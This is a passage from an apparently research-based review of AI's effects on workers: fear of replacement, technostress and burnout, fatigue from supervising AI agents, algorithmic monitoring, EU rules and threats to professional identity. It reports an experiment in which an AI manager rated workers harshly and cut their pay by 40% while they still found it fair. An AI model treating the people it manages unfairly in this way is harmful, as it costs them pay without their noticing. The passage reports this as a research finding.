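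Liang and Wong suggest that some employees sabotage technical procedures to make themselves look irreplaceable and so keep their jobs. Hiding knowledge could serve the same purpose, since the only technician who can fix a machine is harder to dismiss.

Basic task performance had a much weaker link with the fear, at −0.15. Many frightened people apparently keep doing their jobs about as well as before, so an employer that watched only output could miss the problem until people began to resign. Many more people want to quit than do, though, especially when other jobs are scarce.

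### When the threat leads people to learn

Fear of replacement could also push people to learn. *“Remaining Vigilant” While “Enjoying Prosperity”* bases this idea on conservation of resources theory, which was cited in earlier sections to explain withdrawal. People who are losing something they value may work harder to gain something that replaces it. An accountant who expects software to do the bookkeeping might study tax law, which would make her more useful whether or not the software arrives.

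On average, fear of losing a job to AI does not seem to make workers more proactive. Liang and Wong's category of proactive behaviour included active learning, innovation and changing one's own job for the better. Its correlation with the fear was −0.05, not statistically different from zero. But the estimated range of true correlations was very wide, from −0.51 to 0.40. In some groups, more fearful workers tended to be more proactive, and in others they tended to be less so.

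Education explained some of the variation, as the fear discouraged proactive behaviour less in samples with more university graduates. Liang and Wong treat the share of graduates as a measure of learning ability, but graduates also tend to earn more and have more control over their work, which makes it easier to find the time and money for a course. The analysis also compares whole samples, so it can't show that the graduates within a sample were the ones who learned.

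Liang and Wong estimated how close the threat of replacement was from how exposed each sample's occupation was to generative AI. In more exposed occupations, fear of replacement was more strongly linked with strain, withdrawal and resistance, but its link with proactive behaviour such as learning and innovation was no stronger. They advise managers not to exaggerate the urgency of replacement to motivate staff, and their results support this advice.

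Wang and Long (2025), in *The innovation paradox in human-AI symbiosis*, found another possible source of motivation, a sense of duty to improve how the organisation works. They surveyed 250 professionals in China twice, three months apart. AI adoption was linked to a stronger sense of this duty, which was linked to more innovation. Adoption was also linked to more job insecurity, which was linked to less innovation. The link through duty was stronger, and the one through insecurity weaker, among people who practised task crafting, which means changing the tasks in one's own job to suit one's skills. For example, a teacher might let AI draft worksheets and use the time to run a debating club. People need some freedom over their work to do this, and those whose jobs are easiest to automate often have little.

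Learning may make workers harder to replace, but it may not make the fear much easier to live with. In samples with more graduates, the fear was less strongly linked to immediate strain, but just as strongly linked to burnout, anxiety, depression and other longer-term outcomes.

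## Does learning, checking and keeping up with AI exhaust people?

People who find AI stressful to work with tend to be more exhausted, but using it more is not consistently linked to greater burnout. Besides the fear of losing their job, four demands can make working with AI stressful for people: learning a complex tool, checking unreliable output, handling extra work because AI is fast, and adapting when the tools change.

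### One coding task, four demands

Suppose a manager asks a developer, Ana, to use an AI coding assistant to add a search page to an online shop. She has to learn how to describe the task, which files to give the assistant and when to let it change code by itself. It writes the page in minutes, and she then has to check it. The code runs, but one database query would slow down the whole shop on a busy day, and finding it takes her the afternoon. Her manager, who saw the page appear almost at once, gives her two more features to build that week. A month later the company switches to another assistant, and some of what she learned no longer applies.

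In a study by de Souza Santos and colleagues, software professionals described similar experiences. One wrote that reviewing AI code with subtle errors and inefficient queries "actually took longer than writing the feature from scratch". Another wrote that "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster". A third complained of "so many new things that we need to learn each and every week".

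Learning to use the assistant is techno-complexity. The extra features are techno-overload, and also techno-invasion if Ana finishes them at home. Switching to a new assistant is techno-uncertainty. Checking doesn't clearly fit any of the five technostress creators. The remedies differ too. A training course would help Ana use the assistant but wouldn't stop her manager from adding features, and a lighter workload wouldn't make the code any easier to check.

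Of the 121 professionals, 63 said AI made software harder to understand, control or maintain, and 59 described extra or more intense work, including checking and correcting. Another 29 described strain from adapting to the tools and their limits, and 13 reported no difficulty. The question asked for an experience that had made their job more difficult or stressful, so the counts don't measure how common such problems are. But they suggest that problems with the output and the workload come to mind more readily than the effort of adapting.

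### How strongly technostress predicts exhaustion

In *Insights from the Job Demands–Resources Model*, Chuang, Chiang and Lin (2025) surveyed 600 people who worked with AI in various industries, in three waves. They measured AI technostress as a demand and AI efficacy, a person's confidence in using AI, as a resource. Fang and colleagues report that AI technostress was associated with more exhaustion (coefficient 0.33) and AI efficacy with less (−0.16).

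These standardised coefficients indicate a moderate link between technostress and exhaustion, and a small one between AI efficacy and exhaustion. A worker of average exhaustion is more exhausted than half of the sample. If her technostress were one standard deviation higher, the model would predict that she was more exhausted than about 63% of the sample. If her AI efficacy were one standard deviation higher instead, the figure would be about 44%. On a five-point exhaustion scale like the one Zheng and Zhang used, with a standard deviation of 0.88, her score would be about 0.29 points higher in the first case and 0.14 points lower in the second.

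If both coefficients reflected causes, AI efficacy would have to rise by about two standard deviations to cancel out one standard deviation of technostress:

0.33 / 0.16 ≈ 2.1

That would move an average worker into roughly the top 2% for confidence with AI, which is a lot to expect from a training course.

AI efficacy also didn't weaken the link between technostress and its harmful effects, although confident workers were less exhausted overall. Generative AI did weaken the link, so the same kind of tool may both add to a job's demands and help people cope with them.

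Chuang and colleagues also found that people with more AI technostress had more conflict between work and family and were less satisfied with their jobs, although the stress may have made them more productive. If so, employers benefit from it, at least for a while, and have less reason to reduce it.

The researchers give job replacement as an example of AI technostress, so the 0.33 probably reflects fear of losing one's job as well as the strain of learning, checking and keeping up. Surveying people in three waves is better than surveying them once, but being exhausted at the start may have made some of them find AI more stressful.

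### The Romanian survey, stressor by stressor

*The Impact of Technostress Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Lițan, 2025) examines how each technostress creator separately relates to quality of life. *Mental health in the "era" of artificial intelligence*, by the same author, covers anxiety and depression. Both papers report the same average technostress scores from 217 Romanian adults who answered online between December 2024 and February 2025. They evidently describe a single survey, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

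Of the 217 people, 143 were employees, 27 were freelancers, 40 were students, and seven were unemployed, retired or housewives. About 22% of the answers about stress from AI therefore came from people who were mainly studying or not working.

The table shows how each stressor correlates with the outcomes and with negative feelings, such as fear and nervousness, over the past few weeks. The abbreviation "n.s." means not statistically significant.

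| Stressor | Anxiety | Depression | Negative feelings | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-overload | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.12 (n.s.) |
| Techno-invasion | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.35 | −0.19 |
| Techno-complexity | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Techno-insecurity | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| Techno-uncertainty | 0.00 (n.s.) | 0.04 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) | 0.13 (n.s.) |

Four of the five stressors had similar links with anxiety and depression, while techno-uncertainty had almost no link to either. With 217 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.13, so the survey can't show that invasion is worse than complexity.

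When Lițan combined all five stressors into one measure of technostress, its coefficient was 0.342 for anxiety and 0.308 for depression. Technostress therefore accounted for 11.7% of the variation in anxiety. The questionnaire measured only symptoms, although Lițan refers to anxiety and depressive "disorders".

The link between techno-complexity and quality of life was indirect. People who found AI more complex had more negative feelings (0.153), and people with more negative feelings rated their quality of life lower (−0.414):

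0.153 × −0.414 ≈ −0.063

The quality of life scale runs from 16 to 112 and had a standard deviation of about 16.5 points. A complexity score one standard deviation higher went with a quality of life score about one point lower by this route. For techno-insecurity, the standardised figure for the same route was −0.115, or nearly two points. Difficulty with AI seems to have mattered less to people's quality of life than fear for their jobs.

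Overload and invasion had no significant indirect link, but this is weak evidence that they are harmless. They correlated at 0.67 with each other and almost as strongly with insecurity, and such overlap can make each stressor look weaker than it is. Low mood may also come first and make any new tool harder to understand.

Older participants found AI more complex than younger ones did, but reported less invasion and insecurity. Training in the tools might therefore help older workers more than younger ones who understand AI well but can't stop thinking about it in the evening.

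### Checking work that looks finished

Checking someone else's work is tiring partly because the checker doesn't know whether there are mistakes or where they are. Developers know why each line is there when they write a function themselves, but they have to work that out when they review AI code. One participant in the software survey wrote that "you don't have a real deep understanding of what the code does", and another found reviewing and debugging AI code "more mentally exhausting than writing it from scratch".

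Asked separately about changes in their technical work, 58 of the 121 professionals described a shift from writing code to verifying and correcting it, and 36 said technical decisions had become more uncertain or demanding. Some of the extra difficulty came from having too many options. One developer had to choose between AI tools that recommended different methods, and another said the number of choices kept growing.

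Högemann and colleagues found in their interviews that the problem extends beyond programming. They classified 31 passages as concerning reliability, 14 of them about controlling and verifying output. IT5, an information technology worker, disliked getting different answers from ChatGPT "because I cannot rely on it". MA14, the marketer, worried about colleagues without statistical training who put a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and accepted whatever number came out. When such colleagues check too little, they may leave more checking for those who understand the method.

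The interviewees raised problems that the five technostress creators don't cover. The researchers classified 33 passages as about compliance, including data security and copyright, and 12 as about dependence on AI. One interviewee, R&D1, had no guidelines for using AI at work and thought that some people overused it while others didn't know what they could do with it. An employer could relieve this strain by writing clear rules, without changing the tool or the workload.

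Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026), in *At What Cost?*, call the strain of supervising AI output "oversight fatigue". They argue that productivity measures rarely count the attention supervision takes, so managers see the quick first draft but not the hours of review. Their paper is a call for research and has no new data on how many developers are fatigued.

They also cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools reduced developers' productivity by 19%. The tools dated from early 2025, and AI can now complete much longer programming tasks, so the figure is a poor guide to current work. Better tools should leave less to correct but may not reduce checking as much. If the share of faulty functions fell from one in five to one in 200, a developer responsible for a payment system would still have to read all 200 to catch the faulty one, and would probably find it harder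 to stay alert.

### Supervising AI agents

Some workers now supervise AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and may run several at once. In BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), the consulting firm and researchers from the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies. The researchers use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. Workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and headaches, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

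Overseeing AI was the most tiring way of working with it. CHRO Association's *Patterns in AI Use* reports that high levels of oversight went with up to 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the workers most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents, and many were enthusiastic early adopters. These workers are almost the opposite of Brod's early patients, who had trouble adapting to computers at all.

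Only 14% of the AI users had ever experienced brain fry. The figure was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% in management. These figures don't measure burnout, because they count people who had one bad afternoon along with people who had months of fatigue. To answer yes, people also had to decide that their fatigue came from AI rather than from a deadline or a bad night's sleep, and the name "brain fry" may have encouraged them to blame AI.

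*Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a 2026 review, exaggerates the finding by describing the 14% as workers who complained of headaches, brain fog, slow decisions and persistent buzzing. These workers had answered yes to a question about mental fatigue, and nothing in the reports of the survey suggests that each had all of these symptoms.

Supervising an unpredictable system isn't always distressing. Fang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Issa, Jaber and Lakkis of AI in healthcare, in which unpredictability led to either distress or eustress (positive stress), depending on how people appraised it and coped with it. For example, a doctor with time to investigate a surprising AI result might find it interesting, while one with a full waiting room might see it as a delay. If this is right, questionnaires that measure only how unpredictable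 a system is will predict exhaustion poorly.

### When faster tools mean more work

AI can reduce the time a task takes without reducing anyone's hours, because managers assign more tasks or workers take on more. Digital Watch's *Research warns of AI driven burnout risks* describes an eight-month study at an American technology company where employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked longer hours. Some began to write code or do research outside their usual role. They also used AI during breaks and after work, and ran several tasks at once.

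The study suggests that techno-overload and techno-invasion can develop together even when nobody orders the extra work. A person who can start an AI task in one minute may start it during lunch and then have to read the result. A study of one company can't show how common this is, but larger studies suggest something similar. The 2026 review of safety hazards cites an analysis of 164,000 workers at 1,111 employers, which found that AI was making work faster, denser and more complex.

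An older and more widely cited figure deserves less trust. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains Come at a Cost* (2025) reports that in a 2024 poll by Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, 77% of employees who used AI said it had added to their workload. The poll's own summary makes the much stronger claim that the 77% also found AI had decreased their productivity. Upwork, which sells access to "alternative talent pools", also used the poll to recommend that companies draw on them.

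*From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2025) measured burnout among 442 software developers, along with a combined measure of workload and pressure from employers and colleagues to use AI. Developers who faced more of these demands had more burnout (0.398). One participant wrote that "the tools are fine, what they've done to leadership expectations is absolutely awful".

Feng and colleagues conclude that adopting generative AI "heightens burnout by increasing job demands", but their model can't show this. They asked developers how often they used AI but left the answers out of the model. The sample workload questions, such as whether the job requires people to work harder, don't mention AI. Job demands did include pressure to use AI, but its separate contribution narrowly missed statistical significance. The burnout scale also asked whether the workload was manageable, so part of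 the 0.398 association between job demands and burnout comes from measuring workload twice.

Mansuroğlu and Smith reviewed 201 studies of workplace technology in general in *Technostress and employee well-being*, and found that researchers linked overload and invasion to poor wellbeing more often than any other technostress creator. Researchers may also have studied these two more often, so the count doesn't show that they do the most damage.

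### Keeping up with constant change

Techno-uncertainty had almost no correlation with anxiety or depression in the Romanian survey, and it predicted a better quality of life once Lițan accounted for the other stressors (0.206). Lițan suggests that constant change can make people curious and willing to learn. Employers that update their tools often may also be richer and pay better.

A simpler explanation is the wording of the questionnaire. A typical item on uncertainty is a factual statement about how often the technology changes, which a contented person can agree with. Agreeing with an item on overload, as noted earlier, means complaining of a burden. This difference in wording may explain part of the difference between the two stressors.

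Changes in AI matter more in some jobs than in others. All four interviewees who experienced techno-uncertainty worked in research and development or IT, as did all five who experienced techno-complexity. R&D3 felt that "a new model comes out every two weeks" and had to work out how to use it each time. Most of the marketers, whose employers had used AI less, saw little need to study it closely. They may feel more pressure as their employers use it more.

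Some of the pressure comes from other people, not the tools. AI-related fear of missing out is the worry that others are benefiting from AI while one falls behind. MA14 had noticed competitors with AI products that his own company would not have known how to start making. R&D4 thought that if someone with little experience could polish their code with AI, colleagues would feel they had to use it too. This fear resembles the older meaning of techno-insecurity, the feeling that other people know more about new technology.

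Méndez-Suárez, Ćukušić and Ninčević-Pašalić studied this fear at work in 2026 and, according to Fang and colleagues, traced it to combinations of devalued skills, lost autonomy and supervision by AI. The study helps to explain why people feel they must keep up, but it didn't measure burnout, so it can't show that the feeling exhausts them.

### Why using AI doesn't always predict burnout

The survey of 197 Australian workers mentioned earlier, by Thorpe, Bean and Krieg (2026), found no significant direct link between AI use and burnout, though burnout might be expected to rise with use if these demands exhaust people. A sample of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.20 about four times in five, but one of 0.10 less than a third of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong link but not against a weak one.

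A much larger survey did find a weak link between AI use and burnout. Among 6,726 radiologists in China, those who used AI had 1.20 times the odds of burnout, after adjustment for other differences. If 40% of the radiologists who didn't use AI had burnout, about 44% of those who used it would. However, hospitals with too many scans and too few staff may be more likely to adopt AI, so workload could explain both the AI use and the burnout.

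The Australian result is compatible with the finding by Chuang and colleagues, because people can use AI without finding it stressful. Someone who uses it all day to draft routine emails may save an hour, while someone who writes medical software with it may spend that hour checking the output. If AI made the first kind of worker less exhausted and the second kind more exhausted by the same amount, a survey with equal numbers of each would find no link between AI use and exhaustion.

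People who find AI exhausting may also stop using it if their employer lets them, which would make the heaviest users look healthier than they otherwise would. To find out which demands cause exhaustion, researchers would need to ask people how many hours they spend learning to use AI, checking its output and handling extra work, and follow the same people before and after those hours change.

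## What do AI monitoring and algorithmic management do to workers?

A warehouse worker who never uses a chatbot may still work all day under software that counts their movements, ranks them against colleagues and chooses which shelf they go to next. Electronic monitoring is the use of technology to record and analyse what people do at work. Algorithmic management is the use of software, in place of a human manager, to assign work or to monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. It relies on electronic monitoring but also involves acting on the data collected.

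On average, monitored workers are slightly more stressed than unmonitored ones and perform about the same. Most of that research predates current AI. Newer studies suggest that people dislike AI supervision more than human supervision, but few measured stress.

### Watching, scoring and directing

Software can monitor workers without evaluating them. *Mental health monitoring in the workplace using artificial intelligence* (Jack, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies that used AI to track workers' mental health, mostly their stress. In one study, nine American call centre employees rated their stress after each call while wearing a wristband that measured the electrical conductance of their skin. In other studies, researchers recorded the mouse movements of technology staff or fitted police officers with chest straps.

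AI systems that score workers judge their performance as well as monitoring it. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI manager, shown on screen as an avatar, rated people's performance as they worked, and the rating determined their pay.

Directing means telling workers what to do next, as when a delivery app assigns a rider's next order. Software can direct workers without scoring them, though delivery apps usually monitor, score and direct the same rider.

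How an employer can reduce the strain depends on its cause. A rider who objects to location tracking after a shift needs the tracking to stop. A rider with an unfair rating needs someone who can correct it, but a more accurate rating won't help a rider whose app sends orders too quickly.

### How software might wear people down

Researchers discuss loss of autonomy more than any other way that monitoring might harm workers. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, explain its effect using a theory by the sociologist Robert Karasek. In this theory, heavy demands put people into a state of heightened arousal, which turns into strain unless they have enough control over their work to put that energy to use. A warehouse picker who can choose the order of the shelves might save the heavy boxes until after lunch,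 but one who has to follow a screen can't.

The US Government Accountability Office warned that constant monitoring may push people to work at unsafe speeds or stay permanently alert, according to People Matters. It also said that monitoring can improve safety in hazardous places and reveal early signs of health problems.

Opaque judgements are a third possible source of strain. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, argue that people expect an algorithm to judge their behaviour out of context but expect a person to understand what they meant. They may therefore behave stiffly to avoid being misread. A student whose exams were monitored by AI said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now."

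The worry about misreading can be justified. In one study that Jack and colleagues reviewed, software designed to detect stress in 14 office workers was 77% accurate, but only 32% of its stress alerts were correct, and it caught only 26% of the cases of stress. Its accuracy could still be 77% because the workers weren't stressed most of the time.

The fourth route is loss of privacy. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, regard monitoring of thoughts, feelings and the body's internal state as the most invasive kind, followed by monitoring of the body or location, and then of task performance. By this ranking, a wristband that detects stress is more invasive than software that counts keystrokes, even if the employer intends the wristband to help workers.

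Of these routes, loss of privacy has better support from older studies than loss of autonomy. In the same analysis, monitoring had a correlation of 0.34 with feeling that one's privacy had been invaded, based on four samples. Its correlation with autonomy was −0.12, based on only three samples, with a plausible range of −0.33 to 0.10. That is too uncertain to confirm or reject the theory.

### What decades of electronic monitoring show

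Both meta-analyses measured how monitoring relates to stress, satisfaction and performance. Siegel and colleagues combined 70 samples. Ravid and colleagues' figures come from an early version of their analysis, which combined 73 samples, and include a correction for unreliable questionnaires. Brackets show the plausible range for each correlation.

| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues, early version |
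|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |

A correlation of 0.11 is small. If half of a workforce were monitored, the average monitored worker would be more stressed than about 59% of the unmonitored ones, compared with 50% if the two groups were equally stressed. The correlation also varied widely between studies. The spread that Siegel and colleagues report implies that about 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.12 and 0.34, so monitoring may be associated with less stress in some workplaces.

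Employers usually monitor people to make them work better, but neither analysis found a clear overall link between monitoring and performance. Siegel and colleagues found slightly more counterproductive behaviour among monitored workers (0.09), such as wasting the employer's resources or working less than agreed. This may be because people who take monitoring as a sign of distrust retaliate, or because employers install monitoring when staff are already misbehaving.

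Individual studies can make monitoring look much more favourable. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) used data collected from 223 employees in China at two points in time. Monitoring was linked to better performance whether it was meant to develop staff or to prevent misconduct, partly because monitored employees were more confident in their abilities.

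Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.16 in field studies and 0.00 in laboratory studies. They suggest that laboratory studies underestimate the harm. This is plausible, since one experiment asked students to put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes, a task on which their livelihoods did not depend. However, almost all the laboratory studies were experiments, while all but three of the field studies only compared workplaces or asked workers about monitoring. Other working conditions could therefore explain some of the field correlation. For example, many of the field studies took place in call centres, and a call centre that monitors every second may also have angry customers and short breaks.

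Monitoring that gave workers feedback had a much stronger link with stress (0.27) than monitoring that didn't (−0.02). The link with job satisfaction was also more negative with feedback (−0.31) than without it (−0.10). These results suggest that monitoring with feedback does more harm than monitoring alone, although the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways.

Ravid and colleagues' data do not fully support their conclusion that people find monitoring stressful whatever its characteristics. For monitoring meant for safety or administration, the correlation with stress was 0.16, with a plausible range of −0.04 to 0.37, which includes zero. No study of monitoring meant for training and development had measured stress, so a system that only coaches people might cause them little strain.

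Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues included date from 2009 or earlier. A keystroke counter from 1995 recorded far less than current AI can, and a human supervisor usually had to interpret the numbers. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to how people react to electronic monitoring, but a poor guide to how they react when software makes the decisions.

### Is AI a worse supervisor than a person?

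Schlund and Zitek compared monitoring by AI with monitoring by people in four experiments. In the second and third, students met on Zoom to think of ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an AI supposedly monitored and evaluated them. After three minutes, each group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The "AI Technology Feed" was a Zoom account that the researchers had created, so any difference came from what the students believed.

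Students who thought an AI was evaluating them criticised the surveillance more and performed worse than those who thought a human was. Gaskell, in *The Harm Done When Companies Use AI To Monitor Workers*, reports that in one of the studies over 30% criticised the AI, compared with about 7% who criticised the human. In the second experiment, the AI account was in the students' meeting while they worked, whereas the human assistant came into the room to deliver the message, so the AI could have bothered them more because it never left. The third experiment kept both accounts in the room throughout, and the students under AI surveillance still performed worse and felt less autonomy.

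In the fourth experiment, 814 American adults imagined working in a call centre. AI surveillance again made people feel less autonomous and more inclined to resist. These effects were weaker when the stated purpose was to help workers develop than when it was to evaluate them. The main outcomes in these experiments did not include stress or exhaustion, so the findings are evidence of resentment rather than strain.

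A larger experiment suggests that people also object when AI monitors them for their own safety. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge a workplace that was introducing human safety supervisors, an AI system, or both. Compared with those who read about human supervisors, those who read about AI alone expected job satisfaction to be 0.15 standard deviations lower and the work to be 0.11 standard deviations less meaningful. They thought the AI would protect workers just as well but respect their privacy and dignity less.

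Keeping a human supervisor alongside the AI barely helped. Expected satisfaction was still 0.12 standard deviations lower and expected meaningfulness 0.11 lower, which suggests that a "human in the loop" may not reassure staff as much as some employers hope. However, all of these differences are small, and they come from members of the public imagining a job.

People may react less negatively to an AI manager they actually work under than to the idea of one, though not always. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment with people doing paid tasks on an online marketplace. Performance, motivation, perceived fairness and willingness to work for the manager did not differ significantly between AI and human management, yet in a survey for the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. The review also describes five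 other studies, some of them with a manager based on the language model GPT-3 that gave live instructions and feedback. In these studies, people under AI management felt they had lower status and reported more negative emotions.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found that people produced more when they knew an AI would evaluate them, but the quality was lower for a given amount of output. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models, although this didn't appear to explain the difference in quality. Perhaps they expected an AI to judge quantity more carefully than quality.

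Workers' feelings may be a poor guide to whether they are losing out. In the experiment with the on-screen manager, the AI rated people more harshly than human managers did and paid them 40% less, but they remained motivated because they thought the treatment was fair. A survey of their stress or motivation might have shown no problem. The researchers did not find the same pattern with a second AI system, which was even harsher and cut pay by 60% on average.

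### Evidence from riders and other managed workers

Delivery riders and other gig workers work under algorithmic management all day, so studies of them are better evidence of its effects than studies of students on Zoom. Fang and colleagues describe a 2025 survey in which Dong and colleagues gave 953 delivery riders in China a standard burnout questionnaire. Several dimensions of algorithmic management were associated with more burnout. People Matters reports that a University of Cambridge study of food delivery and ride-hailing workers also found persistent anxiety about algorithmic oversight and customer ratings.

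Gig workers often have unstable incomes and no sick pay, which could exhaust them whether an app or a person manages them. Riders who need the money most may also work the longest hours, and so feel the app's control most. A one-time survey can't separate these effects from those of the app's control.

Payá Castiblanque and Pizzi's 2024 study has by far the largest sample in Fang and colleagues' review, with 27,252 European workers. Despite its size, it isn't direct evidence that algorithmic management causes burnout. Fang and colleagues don't include it in the 20 studies they list as measuring burnout or part of it, but group it with studies of related topics, such as job stress, general wellbeing and the conditions that may lead to burnout.

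In a survey of 475 Chinese gig workers by Gao and colleagues (2025), those who felt more controlled by algorithms gave poorer service, and burnout mediated the link. This path was weaker where the algorithm was more transparent. For example, a rider who knows that a late delivery counts for less in heavy rain might worry less about storms and take fewer risks to arrive on time.

Transparency may improve how workers feel about monitoring without making it less stressful. Ravid and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, but found no significant difference in stress between types of monitoring. Knowing the rules makes a system more predictable, but it doesn't slow the pace of work, and targets can still be impossible to meet.

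### From algorithmic control to fear of replacement

The studies of gig workers don't show whether ordinary employees react the same way. In *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health*, Ma, Chen and Jing (2026) surveyed 338 full-time employees in China, in sectors such as logistics, manufacturing and technology services. They proposed that algorithmic management takes away people's control over their work, which makes them more afraid of being replaced by AI, and that this fear damages their health.

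The standardised coefficients were 0.505 from algorithmic management to frustrated autonomy, 0.391 from frustrated autonomy to fear of replacement, and −0.234 from that fear to health:

0.505 × 0.391 × −0.234 ≈ −0.046

The full chain is therefore a small part of the total association of −0.476. Frustrated autonomy alone accounted for −0.136 and fear of replacement alone for −0.077. The largest part, −0.216, went through neither. If the model is right, giving workers back control over their work and convincing them that their jobs are safe would still leave nearly half of the problem in place. Pace and loss of privacy could explain some of the rest, but the survey didn't measure them as separate steps.

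The link between algorithmic management and frustrated autonomy is probably weaker than it looks, because the measures overlap. One of the four items on algorithmic management is about the algorithm restricting people's freedom to make decisions, which is very close to frustrated autonomy.

The order of the steps is also uncertain. When Ma and colleagues reversed it, so that fear of replacement came before frustrated autonomy, the model fitted exactly as well. They prefer their original order for a theoretical reason: they argue that people who have lost control become more sensitive to threats. But someone who already expects a machine to take their job might also resent its instructions more.

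Although the title refers to "health", the survey measured wellbeing, using a modified version of a five-item World Health Organization questionnaire that covers good mood, energy and interest in life. It did not measure illness, injury or sleep disorders. It also left out employees with little exposure to algorithmic management, so it can compare heavier exposure only with moderate exposure, not with no exposure.

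### Worry about surveillance and actual surveillance

Most of this field evidence concerns workers' perceptions of surveillance. A 2024 study of more than 3,500 workers in Canada, reported by Scientific American, found that those who thought their employer was watching them felt more pressure and stress, and less autonomy and privacy. Ma and colleagues also measured perceptions, as did Gao and colleagues. Even the meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues included studies in which workers reported how much monitoring they faced.

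Perceived and actual surveillance can differ widely. If a company stops recording keystrokes but tells nobody, staff will be just as worried as before. If it then secretly starts to analyse their emails, their level of worry will still be the same.

Anxious or exhausted workers may also be more likely to notice cameras. If so, stress would increase perceived surveillance, and removing the cameras would help less than the correlation between the two suggests.

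Few studies have measured both actual and perceived monitoring. Researchers could compare an employer's records of what its software collects with what staff believe it collects, and test which better predicts exhaustion. If beliefs mattered more, an honest explanation of the monitoring would help staff who overestimate it. But it might frighten those who underestimate it, and the employer would have to collect less data to help them.

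### How European law treats monitoring

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the exception narrowly and does not accept general monitoring of stress at work as a safety measure. An employer therefore could not justify a stress-detecting wristband just by calling it a wellbeing programme. The ban doesn't cover systems that count parcels or rank drivers by speed.

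The Platform Work Directive treats algorithmic management more directly as a hazard. Companies that organise work through an app must assess the risks their automated systems pose to workers' safety and health, including psychosocial risks, and take steps to prevent harm. They must not use these systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers. They also must not process personal data about anyone's emotional or psychological state.

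Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and its duties bind companies only through those laws. The duties on psychosocial risk cover only workers with an employment relationship, so they don't apply to a genuinely self-employed rider, even if the same app sets the rider's pace of work. The directive doesn't cover warehouses and offices that are not platforms, but a 1989 EU directive already requires employers in general to assess risks to their workers' health.

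## What happens when AI takes over the work that defines a profession?

When an employer adopts AI, workers can keep their job, salary and colleagues and still lose the part of the work they defined themselves by. P7, an engineer whom Alami and colleagues interviewed at a Danish software company, said that "being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was". He said he now prompts an AI and then reads the code.

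Professional identity threat is the sense that AI devalues the skills, judgment or status by which a person defines their occupation. It differs from fear of dismissal because job security would not give workers back the work that AI has taken over. Researchers have described the threat in detail among software engineers but less fully in other occupations, and they have done little to test whether it harms wellbeing.

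### What work supplies besides an income

Jahoda thought that a job provides identity, among other things. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, Selenko, Bankins and colleagues (2022) explain where that identity comes from. People see themselves as members of an occupation, organisation or team and do what its members typically do, and colleagues and managers recognise them for it. This identity gives people self-esteem, a sense of belonging and meaning, and the feeling of being the same person over time.

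One of their examples is a loan consultant at a large bank who is proud of deciding on loans worth millions of euros. Over time, the bank hands these decisions to an algorithm that is faster and more precise but unintelligible. The example draws on *What do i do in a world of artificial intelligence?*, in which Strich, Mayer and Fiedler studied AI systems that make decisions in place of employees and don't let them influence or overrule the result.

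The loan consultant could keep the job and still lose a great deal. Years of practice in judging borrowers would count for little (skill). The consultant would no longer weigh each case (judgment) and could not point to a new factory and say "I approved that" (authorship). Clients would have less reason to seek the consultant's good opinion (status), and little would distinguish loan consultants from other clerks at the bank (membership of a group). The consultant might still score as fully secure on a job insecurity questionnaire.

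Selenko and colleagues expect the effect of AI to depend on what it does to particular tasks. It can complement a task, as when software analyses video of an operation while the surgeon is still operating. It can also replace a task, as at the bank, or create new ones, such as training an AI system or explaining its results to colleagues. Replacement poses the greater threat, because people can no longer do the work that confirmed who they were. But they may welcome it if the lost task kept them from the work they wanted to do. A social worker who chose the job to help families might be glad to lose the paperwork.

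This framework is theoretical, not empirical, and in 2022 its developers could still describe all AI as limited to a single domain. A tool that complements someone's work may now replace much of it within a year or two. A senior manager at the Danish company, which had begun adopting AI only about a year before the study, told Alami and colleagues that one software developer had not written any code in the past month.

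### Which changes do people find threatening?

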